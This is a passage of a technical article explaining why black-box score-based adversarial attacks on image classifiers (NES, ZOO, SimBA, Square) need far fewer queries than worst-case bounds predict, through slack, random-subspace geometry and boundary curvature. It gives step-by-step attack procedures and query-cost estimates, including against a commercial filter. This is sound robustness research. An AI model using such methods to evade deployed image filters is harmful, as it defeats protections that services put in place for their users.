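# Why practical black-box attacks on image classifiers need far fewer queries than worst-case bounds predict

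## Score-based attacks, their predicted query counts and the observed ones

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the attacker makes small changes to the pixel values, often too faint for a person to notice. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks such as Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three color channels. Each such image is a list of 268,203 numbers, and the length of this list is the input dimension, d.

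A perturbation budget ε limits how far the attacker may move from the original image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common ImageNet budget is 0.05 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), and typical ImageNet budgets are 4 or 5. A change of 0.05 in every input of Inception-v3 has a Euclidean length of about 26, so the ℓ∞ budget allows larger changes overall. Query counts under the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. Counts for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, are also not directly comparable with those for targeted attacks, which are harder because they must produce one particular class.

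In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Commercial services do not release their weights, so an attacker there works in the black-box setting, sending images and reading the model's outputs. Each evaluation of the model on one image is a query. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the model's class scores, while in a decision-based attack the attacker receives only the predicted label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the score-based task as starting from a correctly classified image and finding a misclassified one within a perturbation budget, using at most n queries. The attacker usually tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and succeeds once the margin is negative.

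Attackers need far fewer queries when a classifier returns scores as well as labels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 and needed a median of 11,550 queries with full scores, against 2.7 million with labels alone. One commercial image filter charged $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so a million-query attack would have cost about $2,400.

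### From scores to gradients

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the classification loss, moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls it back to the nearest point inside the budget. That direction is the gradient rescaled to unit length under ℓ2, and the vector of the gradient's signs under ℓ∞, where every pixel moves up or down by the same amount.

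Without the weights, an attacker can still measure slopes. The directional derivative of the loss L at image x along a direction v is the rate at which L changes as x moves along v, and two queries give an estimate:

D_v L(x) ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x)] / h

This is a finite difference. A smaller h reduces the error from curvature but makes the result more sensitive to rounding and noise. If v changes only one pixel value, the result is one component of the gradient. The query at x serves for all components, so a full gradient takes d + 1 queries, or 268,204 for Inception-v3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) preferred the symmetric version in *ZOO*, the first black-box attack to use finite differences on deep networks in this way. The symmetric version compares x + hv with x − hv, which is more accurate but takes 2d queries, or 536,406. Each step of gradient descent needs a new gradient, and Chen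 and colleagues expected hundreds of steps. Even for the small images in tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, one full gradient takes more than 20,000 queries, according to *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019).

Ilyas and colleagues applied natural evolution strategies (NES) to black-box attacks. To find changes that raise the loss, the attacker tests random directions instead of single pixels.

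1. Draw a random direction u, with an independent Gaussian value for every input.
2. Query the model at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is small (0.001 in their experiments).
3. Subtract the second loss from the first and multiply u by the difference. A direction that changes the loss a lot gets a large weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight.
4. Repeat for n directions, add up the weighted directions and divide by 2nσ. The sum is the gradient estimate.
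5. Move every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of the estimate, then clip the image back into the budget.
6. Start again from the new image, until the classifier errs or the queries run out.

For small σ, the difference in step 3 is close to 2σ times the slope along u. The slope times u, averaged over all Gaussian directions, equals the gradient, so the estimate is right on average. Any single estimate is poor because it combines only a few dozen random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions.

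*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a close relative of NES that uses one-sided differences. When there are few directions, its bound on the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is about four times the squared length of the gradient. Guessing zero for every component would give an error equal to the squared length. The bound therefore doesn't show that the estimate is any better than guessing zero, yet attacks that use the estimate succeed.

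### Three pessimistic predictions

The simplest prediction multiplies the number of queries needed to estimate a full gradient by the number of attack steps. The count per gradient is "worst case" because it covers every possible gradient vector: with that many queries at one image, finite differences recover all d components. But this count describes one procedure, and it predicts how many queries attacks need only if an attacker needs every component.

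A second kind of prediction comes from the convergence rates of zeroth-order optimization methods, which descend using function values only. Tu and colleagues cite a rate of order √(d/T) for convex losses, where T is the number of steps, and note that the same rate appears for nonconvex losses. At this rate, T must grow in proportion to d to reach a fixed accuracy. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) prove a far worse bound for attacks that estimate gradients, in which T grows with d³. At 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, another common ImageNet size, d³ is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, before any constants.

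These rates hold for the worst case over a broad class of loss functions, such as those whose slope never exceeds some constant. They bound the number of steps until the loss is near its minimum or, for nonconvex losses, until the gradient is nearly zero. Because the rates are upper bounds, the method may need fewer steps. An attacker also stops as soon as the margin turns negative, which can happen while the loss is still steep and far from its optimum.

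Only a lower bound can rule out attacks that need few queries. A minimax lower bound gives the number of queries that even the best method needs on the hardest function in a class. A linear loss shows why this number can depend on the input dimension d. Suppose the gradient may point anywhere and the attacker probes fewer than d directions by a fixed rule. Then some nonzero gradient is perpendicular to all of them, and every slope the attacker measures is zero. The textbook minimax bounds for convex optimization from function values also grow with d. These bounds allow for functions chosen to defeat the method, but trained classifiers are not chosen for that purpose.

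There are also lower bounds for attacks on learned classifiers, but they count queries for a different kind of attack. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm but not the training set. They ask how many queries this attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier completely, with probability 0.99 over training sets. For networks with quadratic activations on a synthetic task about spheres, they argue for a lower bound proportional to d. Because the classifier is trained, this result is closer to practice than a minimax bound over all functions. But each query returns only one label, and the attacker must learn enough from the queries to perturb the whole distribution without making more. Published query counts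 are for attacks that use scores and start afresh on each image, so they do not contradict this bound.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives an optimality result for NES. When there are far fewer queries than input dimensions, NES nearly coincides with least-squares estimation, which has the smallest variance among estimators that fit the measured slopes. The paper's explicit bound on the difference between the two methods is loose. With 100 queries and 300,000 input dimensions, it is 5/4 of the squared gradient length, which is more than the least-squares term can reach. The approximation still holds because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The theorem assumes that the gradient is arbitrary and completely unknown. This assumption fails for real images, as the same paper shows by using prior knowledge about gradients to cut the query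 count.

### What attackers actually pay

Chen and colleagues used ZOO to attack Inception-v3 without a target class and succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. They stopped each attempt after 192,000 coordinate estimates, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate one full gradient by symmetric differences. They achieved this by searching for a perturbation on a 32 × 32 × 3 grid and enlarging it to full size, which reduced the search to 3,072 variables.

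Targeted attacks show how many of ZOO's remaining queries came from measuring one coordinate at a time. Tu and colleagues ran ZOO on 50 ImageNet images and needed 2,226,405 queries on average to reach a first success, with 76% of attacks succeeding. AutoZOOM with simple image resizing needed 14,229 and always succeeded. Both searched a space of the same reduced size, about 1.15% of the original, so the smaller space cannot explain the difference. Part of the saving did come from accepting more distortion, as AutoZOOM's first successful images had about three times as much as ZOO's.

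Untargeted NES attacks show the gap between predicted and observed query counts most clearly. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) reports that NES needed an average of 1,735 queries against Inception-v3 under ℓ∞, about 155 times fewer than estimating a single full gradient would take. At the paper's 100 queries per step, that is about 17 steps. Under ℓ2, the average was 2,938 queries.

Recent measurements are lower still. As a baseline for a defense they propose, Javeri and colleagues ran older attacks on undefended networks, with a cap of 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the Square attack of 2020 succeeded on 99.47% of images with 134 queries on average. Square doesn't estimate a gradient, but tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the margin. Bandits, the attack from *Prior Convictions*, succeeded on 87.05% with 252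 queries. It does estimate gradients, and the d³ bound applies to attacks of that kind. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), another defense paper, also reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands.

The gap between predicted and observed query counts is much smaller for small images. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a statistical model to the scores already seen and uses it to choose the next query. It needed 216 queries on average for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, and 341 for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. A full gradient on MNIST takes 785 queries, less than four times GRAPE's average. The perturbation budgets were also loose, at 0.3 and 0.2 respectively under ℓ∞, and on MNIST even random search succeeded after 1,971 queries on average. From MNIST to Inception-v3, the input dimension grows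 342-fold, while the reported query counts grow only roughly eightfold, from GRAPE's 216 to NES's 1,735.

### Failed images and query caps

The average of 1,735 covers successful attacks only. Ilyas and colleagues stopped every attempt at 10,000 queries, and the NES attack under ℓ∞ had failed on 22.2% of images by then. Those images may need 11,000 queries or a million, or they may have no adversarial perturbation of the allowed size. Statisticians call such data censored. The last column of the table gives a lower bound on the average over all images, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

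| Attack and norm | Network | Cap | Success | Mean queries, successes only | Floor with failures at the cap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, ℓ∞ | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 77.8% | 1,735 | 3,570 | Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* |
| NES, ℓ2 | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | 65.6% | 2,938 | 5,367 | same |
| NES, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 89.6% | 1,397 | 2,292 | same |
| NES, ℓ∞ | VGG16 | 10,000 | 89.5% | 764 | 1,734 | same |
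| Bandits, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 87.05% | 252 | 349 | Javeri and colleagues |
| Square, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 99.47% | 134 | 138 | same |

The query cap alone can greatly change an attack's average query count, so a lower average need not mean a better attack. In *Prior Convictions*, Bandits averaged 722 queries on ResNet-50 with a cap of 10,000 and failed on 3.4% of images. Javeri and colleagues report an average of 252 for the same attack and architecture with a cap of 1,000. The two results are consistent if the additional tenth of images that succeeded under the higher cap took around 5,000 queries each. Settings and image samples may differ between the papers, so this shows only that the cap could explain the difference.

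A median over all images, including failures, avoids most of this problem because the cap cannot affect it if more than half of the attacks succeed. The targeted NES result of Ilyas and colleagues is also more reliable, because 99.2% of attacks succeeded under a cap of one million queries. The median was 11,550 queries.

Censoring shrinks the gap without closing it. Even the floor of 3,570 for NES is about 75 times below the price of one gradient, and more than three-quarters of images fell within the 10,000-query cap. For the remaining fifth the data leave open that the pessimistic predictions are right. What needs explaining is why most images are so cheap, and researchers have proposed six answers:

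- An attacker may need only a small share of the gradient, because even a direction weakly aligned with it can raise the loss enough when the budget exceeds the smallest perturbation that works.
- Successful perturbations may lie in subspaces with far fewer than d dimensions, where a search is cheaper.
- Classifiers may be especially sensitive to low spatial frequencies, the slowly varying patterns in an image, which a small set of numbers can describe.
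- The signs of the derivatives may be enough, and an attacker can test many signs at once by flipping whole groups of pixels.
- The loss may be smooth enough, and the decision boundary flat enough, that a slope measured at one point stays useful over a long move.
- The true cost may follow an effective dimension much smaller than d, if the gradient or the curvature of the loss is concentrated in few directions.

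## How much of the gradient an attack has to find

An attack succeeds once the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the true class ties with another class for the highest score. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) based a very simple attack on this in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, arguing that when the boundary is close, the exact direction in which the image is changed matters little.

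How much of the gradient an attack has to find depends on the budget ε and the boundary distance r, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on a given image. The ratio ε/r is the slack. With a slack of 10, the attacker may travel ten times the shortest distance to the boundary. The explanation assumes only that the boundary is nearly flat over the distance traveled, and it holds whichever way the gradient points.

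### The count for a linear classifier

Suppose that the margin near an image x is linear, so that a perturbation v changes it from m(x) to m(x) + g·v, where g is the gradient of the margin. The shortest way to bring the margin to zero is to move straight against g, and the length of that move is r = m(x)/‖g‖. An attacker who instead moves a distance ε at an angle θ to this best direction lowers the margin by ε‖g‖ cos θ. The attack therefore succeeds if

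cos θ ≥ r/ε

This cosine measures how closely the attacker's direction aligns with the gradient, the best direction. A slack of 10 requires a cosine of only 0.1, so a direction 84 degrees from the gradient, almost perpendicular to it, is good enough.

To find such a direction, the attacker probes k random directions and adds them up weighted by their slopes, as in NES, but here the directions are exactly perpendicular to each other. The sum is the projection of the gradient onto the k-dimensional subspace they span. No other direction in that subspace is more closely aligned with the gradient, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*.

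The alignment follows from Pythagoras's theorem. In a full set of d perpendicular directions, the squared cosines between the gradient and each direction add up to 1. Since the directions are random, each squared cosine is 1/d on average, so k directions capture k/d of the gradient's squared length. The alignment is the square root of that share, about √(k/d). Setting it equal to r/ε gives

k ≈ d (r/ε)²

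For d = 150,528 and a slack of 10, k is about 1,500. With one-sided differences, the attacker makes about 1,500 queries, compared with 150,529 for a full gradient. The resulting estimate captures 1% of the gradient's squared length.

Chance has almost no effect on the alignment at this size. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) uses a standard bound, under which the alignment is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). By this bound, the alignment in the example is above 0.09 in about 99.9% of draws.

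Real attacks spread their probes over many steps, and on a linear margin this works as well as pooling them all in one gradient estimate. Steps based on fresh random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so T equal steps produce a perturbation only about √T times as long as one step, while the margin falls T times as far. The alignment of the whole perturbation is therefore about √T times that of one step, which matches the pooled estimate. In the ℓ2 attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, NES made ten queries per step on Inception-v3, so the alignment of a single step was at most about 0.006 on average, but the whole perturbation was better aligned.

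This also explains how attacks can succeed with gradient estimates whose mean squared error is larger than that of guessing zero, as in the bound of Tu and colleagues. Every component of an estimate perpendicular to the gradient adds to the mean squared error, but on a linear margin those components only use up part of the budget.

### Why unguided probing cannot do better

*Prior Convictions* states the attacker's task as a gradient estimation problem: from a limited number of queries, find the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues write the probes as the rows of a matrix A and the measured slopes as a vector y, so that Ag = y. With fewer probes than dimensions, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. Least squares picks the shortest of them:

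ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

This vector is the projection of g onto the span of the probes. The NES estimate is Aᵀy, up to scale, which omits only the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ that corrects for overlap between the probes. For 100 probes in 268,203 dimensions, scaled to length 1 on average, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ lie between roughly 0.96 and 1.04, so the correction is small.

If the gradient is arbitrary, no estimate is better than its projection onto the probed directions. Anything added to the projection would have to lie in directions the attacker has not probed, where the gradient's component is as likely to be negative as positive. A guess therefore makes the estimate longer without raising its expected inner product with the gradient. Choosing each probe based on earlier results doesn't help either, because the unseen part of the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining dimensions. Each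 new probe captures 1/d of the gradient's squared length on average, whichever new direction the attacker picks.

The formula k ≈ d(r/ε)² can therefore be used to judge attacks as well as to design them. An attack that regularly succeeds with far fewer probes on a nearly linear margin must be using some regularity in the gradient. A low query count is no evidence of such a regularity if the attack needs at least as many probes as the formula gives.

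### Random subspaces of real networks

Trained networks are not linear, so the derivation needs a check against their actual boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, provide both a theorem and measurements. They restrict the perturbation to a random subspace S of dimension m and ask for the length r_S of the shortest perturbation in S that changes the label. For a linear classifier with L classes, they prove that

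√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r

with a probability above 1 − 2(L+1)δ. Here δ is a small number of one's choice, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and δ and approach 1 as m grows.

For two classes, the fastest the margin can fall within S is the length of the gradient's projection onto S, so r_S/r equals the length of the gradient divided by the length of that projection. A random projection keeps about √(m/d) of a vector's length, and a standard lemma bounds the fluctuations. A union bound extends the result to many classes. Setting r_S equal to the budget ε again gives m = d(r/ε)².

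With 1,000 classes, δ has to be very small. At δ = 0.05, the value for which the paper plots ζ₁ and ζ₂, the guaranteed probability would be negative. At δ = 10⁻⁵ it is 98%, and for m = 1,500, r_S is then within about 10% of √(d/m) · r.

The theorem also covers a single random direction (m = 1), though with much looser constants. The boundary in that direction is typically about √d times r away, or 388r for d = 150,528. This is why random noise rarely fools a classifier that has adversarial examples very close by. A random subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor from 388 to 10.

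For nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues need a limit on curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying on one side of it, and they do this for both sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary, and a flat boundary has κ = 0. The relation r_S ≈ √(d/m) · r survives, with extra factors of 0.875 in the lower bound and 1.45 in the upper one, if

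κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂d)

holds for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter, with r as the distance to that class. The condition has a simple geometric meaning. To reach the boundary within S, the attacker travels a distance of about r√(d/m), mostly sideways. Over that distance, a boundary of curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by at most about κr²d/(2m), and the condition keeps this below a tenth of r. For m = d/100, the radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times the boundary distance.

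Fawzi and colleagues could not estimate κ reliably in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked nearly flat in these slices, except where the boundaries of two different classes meet. Comparing r_S with its predicted value on 1,000 random images per network gives more direct evidence. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ratio of measured to predicted distance.

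| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is very good, but both distances in each ratio are approximate. Fawzi and colleagues estimated them with a method similar to DeepFool, a white-box attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that DeepFool overshoots badly on some networks. On ResNet-50, its median perturbation was 0.31, compared with 0.09 for an improved version. An overshoot that increases r and r_S by the same factor cancels out of the ratio. If DeepFool overshoots more in the full space than in a subspace, the true ratios are higher than the table suggests.

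A different kind of experiment gives the same scaling. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran projected gradient descent on a ResNet-50 for 10,000 ImageNet images, letting the attack change only m randomly chosen pixel values. For each m, they plotted the success rate against the perturbation budget. Under ℓ2, the curves for different m nearly coincided once the budget was multiplied by √(m/d), as the linear model predicts. The same pattern held for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because these attacks are white-box, the results show where adversarial examples lie but don't measure how many queries it takes to find them.

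Under ℓ∞, Godfrey and colleagues found that the curves coincided when they multiplied the budget by m/d instead of √(m/d). Changing m pixel values by ε each lowers a linear margin by ε times the sum of their m absolute derivatives, which is m/d of the reduction from changing all d values. A black-box attacker usually does better by changing every pixel according to the sign of a rough gradient estimate. If the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, using the signs of an estimate from k probes lowers the margin by about √(k/d) of the maximum possible amount. The formula k ≈ d(r/ε)² then holds under ℓ∞ too, with r and ε measured in that norm.

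Ilyas and colleagues tested how rough such an estimate can be. They took a single ℓ∞ step of 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of them. On a linear margin, the step achieves a fifth of the full effect, so it works wherever the slack is at least 5.

### Fixed steps and the SimBA attack

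The attack of Guo and colleagues, called SimBA, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. In its basic form it changes one pixel value at a time:

1. Pick a pixel value at random that the attack has not tried before.
2. Add a fixed step s to it and query the model.
3. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change. Otherwise subtract s instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
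4. If neither change helps, leave the pixel value alone.
5. Repeat until the classifier errs.

Since no direction comes up twice, the perturbation after k accepted steps has length s√k. Every accepted step is equally long, so the attack uses only the sign of each slope, and a steep direction gets no more weight than a shallow one. For random directions, the absolute cosine between a direction and the gradient averages √(2/(πd)). Adding up k of them gives an alignment of √(2k/(πd)), about 20% lower than that of the projection. The required number of steps becomes

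k ≈ (π/2) d (r/ε)²

or about 2,400 for d = 150,528 and a slack of 10. Ma and colleagues proved the exact version for Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that also keeps only the sign for each direction. After q random perpendicular directions, its mean squared alignment is [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]/d. SimBA's directions are single pixels and not random mixtures, so π/2 is only an approximation for it. If a few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest, the factor is higher.

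On ResNet-50, SimBA fooled the classifier on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images. It used an average of 1,665 queries, with a median of 944, and its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 3.98. These counts are close to the 1,500 probes and 2,400 steps of the worked example, but this is mostly a coincidence because the example assumed a slack of 10.

Measured boundary distances are much shorter than that assumption implies. *Revisiting DeepFool* reports a median distance of 0.09 for a standard ResNet-50, and three other attacks in the same comparison found 0.10. SimBA's average length is 3.98, so the slack is about 44. With that slack, the formulas give only 77 probes, or 121 fixed steps. SimBA needed far more queries than an unguided attack on a linear classifier would.

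SimBA has no preset budget, however. It stops wherever it first succeeds, so a fairer test holds the step size fixed and predicts the stopping point. On a linear margin with random directions, each step brings the image closer to the boundary by s√(2/(πd)) on average, and the attack must cover a distance r. This gives

k ≈ (r/s) √(πd/2)

and a final length of s√k. The table applies this with s = 0.2, the value Guo and colleagues used. The distance for the untargeted attack is the 0.09 above. The distances for targeted attacks are averages from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), which introduced a white-box attack called DDN. They come from different networks than the ones SimBA attacked: a small network for CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet.

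| SimBA experiment | r | Predicted steps | Predicted length | Reported length | Steps implied by reported length | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.29 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.04 | 104 | 322 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.09 | 220 | 3.0 | 3.98 | 396 | 1,665 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.84 | 2,040 | 9.0 | 9.53 | 2,270 | 7,899 |

The predicted lengths are between 2% and 26% too low, which is good for a model with no adjustable constants. The near-perfect matches for targeted attacks are partly luck, since the networks differ. DDN's average untargeted distance on Inception-v3 was 0.36. Using that distance for the untargeted ImageNet attack would predict a length of 5.9, which is too high.

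The query counts are further off. SimBA used three to four queries for each step implied by the length of its perturbations. On a linear margin it would use 1.5, because the first sign is wrong half the time. Part of the difference comes from curvature. Guo and colleagues found that only 73% of pixel directions lowered the true-class probability with one sign or the other, whereas nearly all would on a linear margin. Each failed direction uses two queries, which raises the expected number to about 2.2 per accepted step. The rest of the difference may come from averaging over images of very different difficulty. SimBA's average perturbation length implies that it changed roughly 400 coordinates. The 1,665 that Dohmatob and colleagues give as the number of perturbed coordinates is the number of queries.

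The NES attack on Inception-v3 allows a second comparison. DDN's median distance on that model was 0.32, so a typical ℓ2 budget of 4 gives a slack of 12.5 and a prediction of about 1,700 probes, or 3,400 queries at two per probe. NES averaged 2,938 queries on the images where it succeeded. But the true distance may be smaller than 0.32, because DDN may not have found the shortest perturbations. On ResNet-50, DDN found a median of 0.17 where the best attack found 0.09. If DDN overshot by the same factor on Inception-v3, the prediction falls to roughly 950 queries, about a third of what NES used.

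With the best available distances, the model that assumes no special structure predicts fewer queries than these attackers made, so their success doesn't require the gradient to have a convenient form. The model doesn't explain why the attacks are less efficient than it predicts. Curvature along the path may be one reason.

### Where the slack is small

Because k is proportional to the square of r/ε, doubling the distance to the boundary or halving the budget quadruples the number of probes. At a slack of 1, k = d and the attacker loses the advantage because it needs the whole gradient. The next table gives the predictions for an ℓ2 budget of 4, using the ResNet-50 distances from *Revisiting DeepFool* and the Inception-v3 distances from the DDN experiments.

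| Network and goal | r | Slack at ε = 4 | Predicted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 0.09 | 44 | 76 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 0.32 | 12.5 | 1,700 |
| ResNet-50 after adversarial training, untargeted | 0.80 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Inception-v3, average target class | 0.84 | 4.8 | 11,800 |
| Inception-v3, hardest of 100 target classes | 1.22 | 3.3 | 25,000 |

Targeted attacks confirm the direction of this effect. SimBA's average rose from 1,665 queries to 7,899 when it had to reach a random target class, even though its perturbations were allowed to be more than twice as long. Label-only attacks allow a comparison at equal query counts. For a fixed number of probes, the model predicts a perturbation of length r√(d/k), so the lengths for targeted and untargeted attacks should differ by the same factor as the boundary distances, which is about 2.3 on Inception-v3. Ma and colleagues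 attacked a vision transformer with 10,000 queries per image. The average perturbation of HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack, was 5.6 for untargeted attacks and 14.2 for targeted ones, a factor of 2.5. For Sign-OPT the factor was 3.0. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the targeted attacks started from an image of the target class.

Slack also varies from image to image. On a linear classifier, an attacker with k probes can fool images whose boundary distance is below about ε√(k/d), a bound that Dohmatob and colleagues prove for random subspaces. Doubling the boundary distance therefore quadruples the number of probes needed. This would produce the skew in SimBA's query counts, where a few hard images pull the mean far above the median. It would also explain some of the NES attacks that ran out of queries. A cap of 10,000 queries allows 5,000 two-sided probes,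 which on Inception-v3 are enough only for images with a slack of at least 7.3.

Tight budgets are harder to test because most published attacks use budgets of similar size. The best evidence is again the white-box experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, in which shrinking the budget had the same effect as shrinking the subspace. At the larger budgets, the success rate dropped noticeably only once the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the pixel values, but at small budgets it dropped before that point.

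Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it resist them, reduces the slack. It raised the median boundary distance of ResNet-50 about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.80. On CIFAR-10, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports average distances of 0.21 for a standard network and 0.70 to 0.73 for two adversarially trained ones. At an unchanged budget, the formula predicts that an attack probing in random directions needs about 80 times as many probes for the ResNet-50 and 11 to 12 times as many for the CIFAR-10 networks. An attack whose query count rose much less would have to be choosing directions better than random on the adversarially trained network, or wasting many of its queries on the standard one.

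## When a low-dimensional subspace contains adversarial perturbations

An attacker can need fewer queries than random probing does by searching only a subspace that is likely to contain the gradient. Papers on adversarial examples often describe perturbations as low-dimensional, but this can mean four different things, and two of them don't reduce the number of queries.

| Claim | Dimension for ImageNet | What the attacker must know in advance | Effect on queries |
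|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient at one image is a single direction | 1 | The gradient itself | None |
| The gradients of all class scores at one image span few directions | At most 1,000, the number of classes | Those directions, which differ between images | None |
| The gradients of many images lie close to one shared subspace | Depends on the network | The subspace | Possibly a large saving |
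| A random subspace contains a successful perturbation | About d(r/ε)² | Nothing | A saving over the full gradient if the slack is large |

A gradient is a single direction, but this doesn't by itself make the search easier, because an attacker who doesn't already know that direction still has to search all d dimensions for it.

The number of directions at one image is limited because the loss is computed from the class scores. A network with C classes returns C scores, whose gradients form the rows of a C × d matrix J, the Jacobian. The gradient of any loss computed from the scores is a weighted sum of those rows, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortest adversarial perturbation also lies in this subspace when the scores are linear near the image. It points along the row for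 the closest rival class minus the row for the true class.

Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) prove in *Model-centric Data Manifold* that, for a classifier with C classes, the gradients of the log-probabilities span at most C − 1 dimensions. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and any one of them can be computed from the others. For ImageNet, the span has at most 999 dimensions, compared with 150,528 input dimensions.

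A black-box attacker can't use this 999-dimensional subspace, because it is unknown and differs from image to image. Each query returns all the scores, so one probe along a direction u gives the slope of every score along u. But each slope is only the component of one row of J along u, and the rows' components in unprobed directions remain unknown. Finding the span of the rows therefore takes as many probes as finding a single gradient.

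A subspace shared by many images is more useful, because the attacker can learn it once and use it again. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, consider the shortest perturbation for each image, scaled so that all of them have length 1. Suppose that projecting them onto one m-dimensional subspace S keeps at least a share 1 − ξ of the length of nearly every one. If the boundaries are flat enough, there is a single vector of length at most

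√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

with e ≈ 2.718, that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of all images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it.

Such a universal perturbation needs almost no queries, but it may have to be long. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the normals of the boundaries span 999 dimensions. The bound on the length needed to fool 80% of images is then 261 times the boundary distance, not much below the 388 times typical of a random direction. An attacker who searches S separately for each image needs a perturbation only 1/(1 − ξ) times as long as the boundary distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that m is typically larger than the number of classes for deep networks.

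Choosing a random subspace requires no prior knowledge. A subspace of dimension m chosen this way contains a successful perturbation if the slack is at least about √(d/m), even if the gradients of different images have nothing in common.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that if the training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, standard training leaves two-layer networks with large gradients perpendicular to it. Knowing the data subspace doesn't by itself narrow the search for adversarial perturbations much, because a low-dimensional subspace leaves many perpendicular dimensions to search.

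### Fooling rate, pointwise margin and viability

Dohmatob and colleagues analyze random and shared subspaces with one theory. Their binary classifier labels a point x positive if its score f(x) is above zero and negative otherwise. The attacker tries to get positive points labeled negative by adding perturbations from a k-dimensional subspace V.

The fooling rate of V is the share of positive points for which this is possible with an ℓ2 budget of ε:

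FR(V; ε) = P(f(X + v) ≤ 0 for some v in V with ‖v‖ ≤ ε | f(X) > 0)

This rate depends only on the classifier's own labels, whether or not they are correct. It is also the highest rate any attacker could reach inside V, since one successful perturbation per point is enough.

Whether V contains such a perturbation depends on how close the point is to the boundary and how well V aligns with the gradient. For closeness, Dohmatob and colleagues use the pointwise margin,

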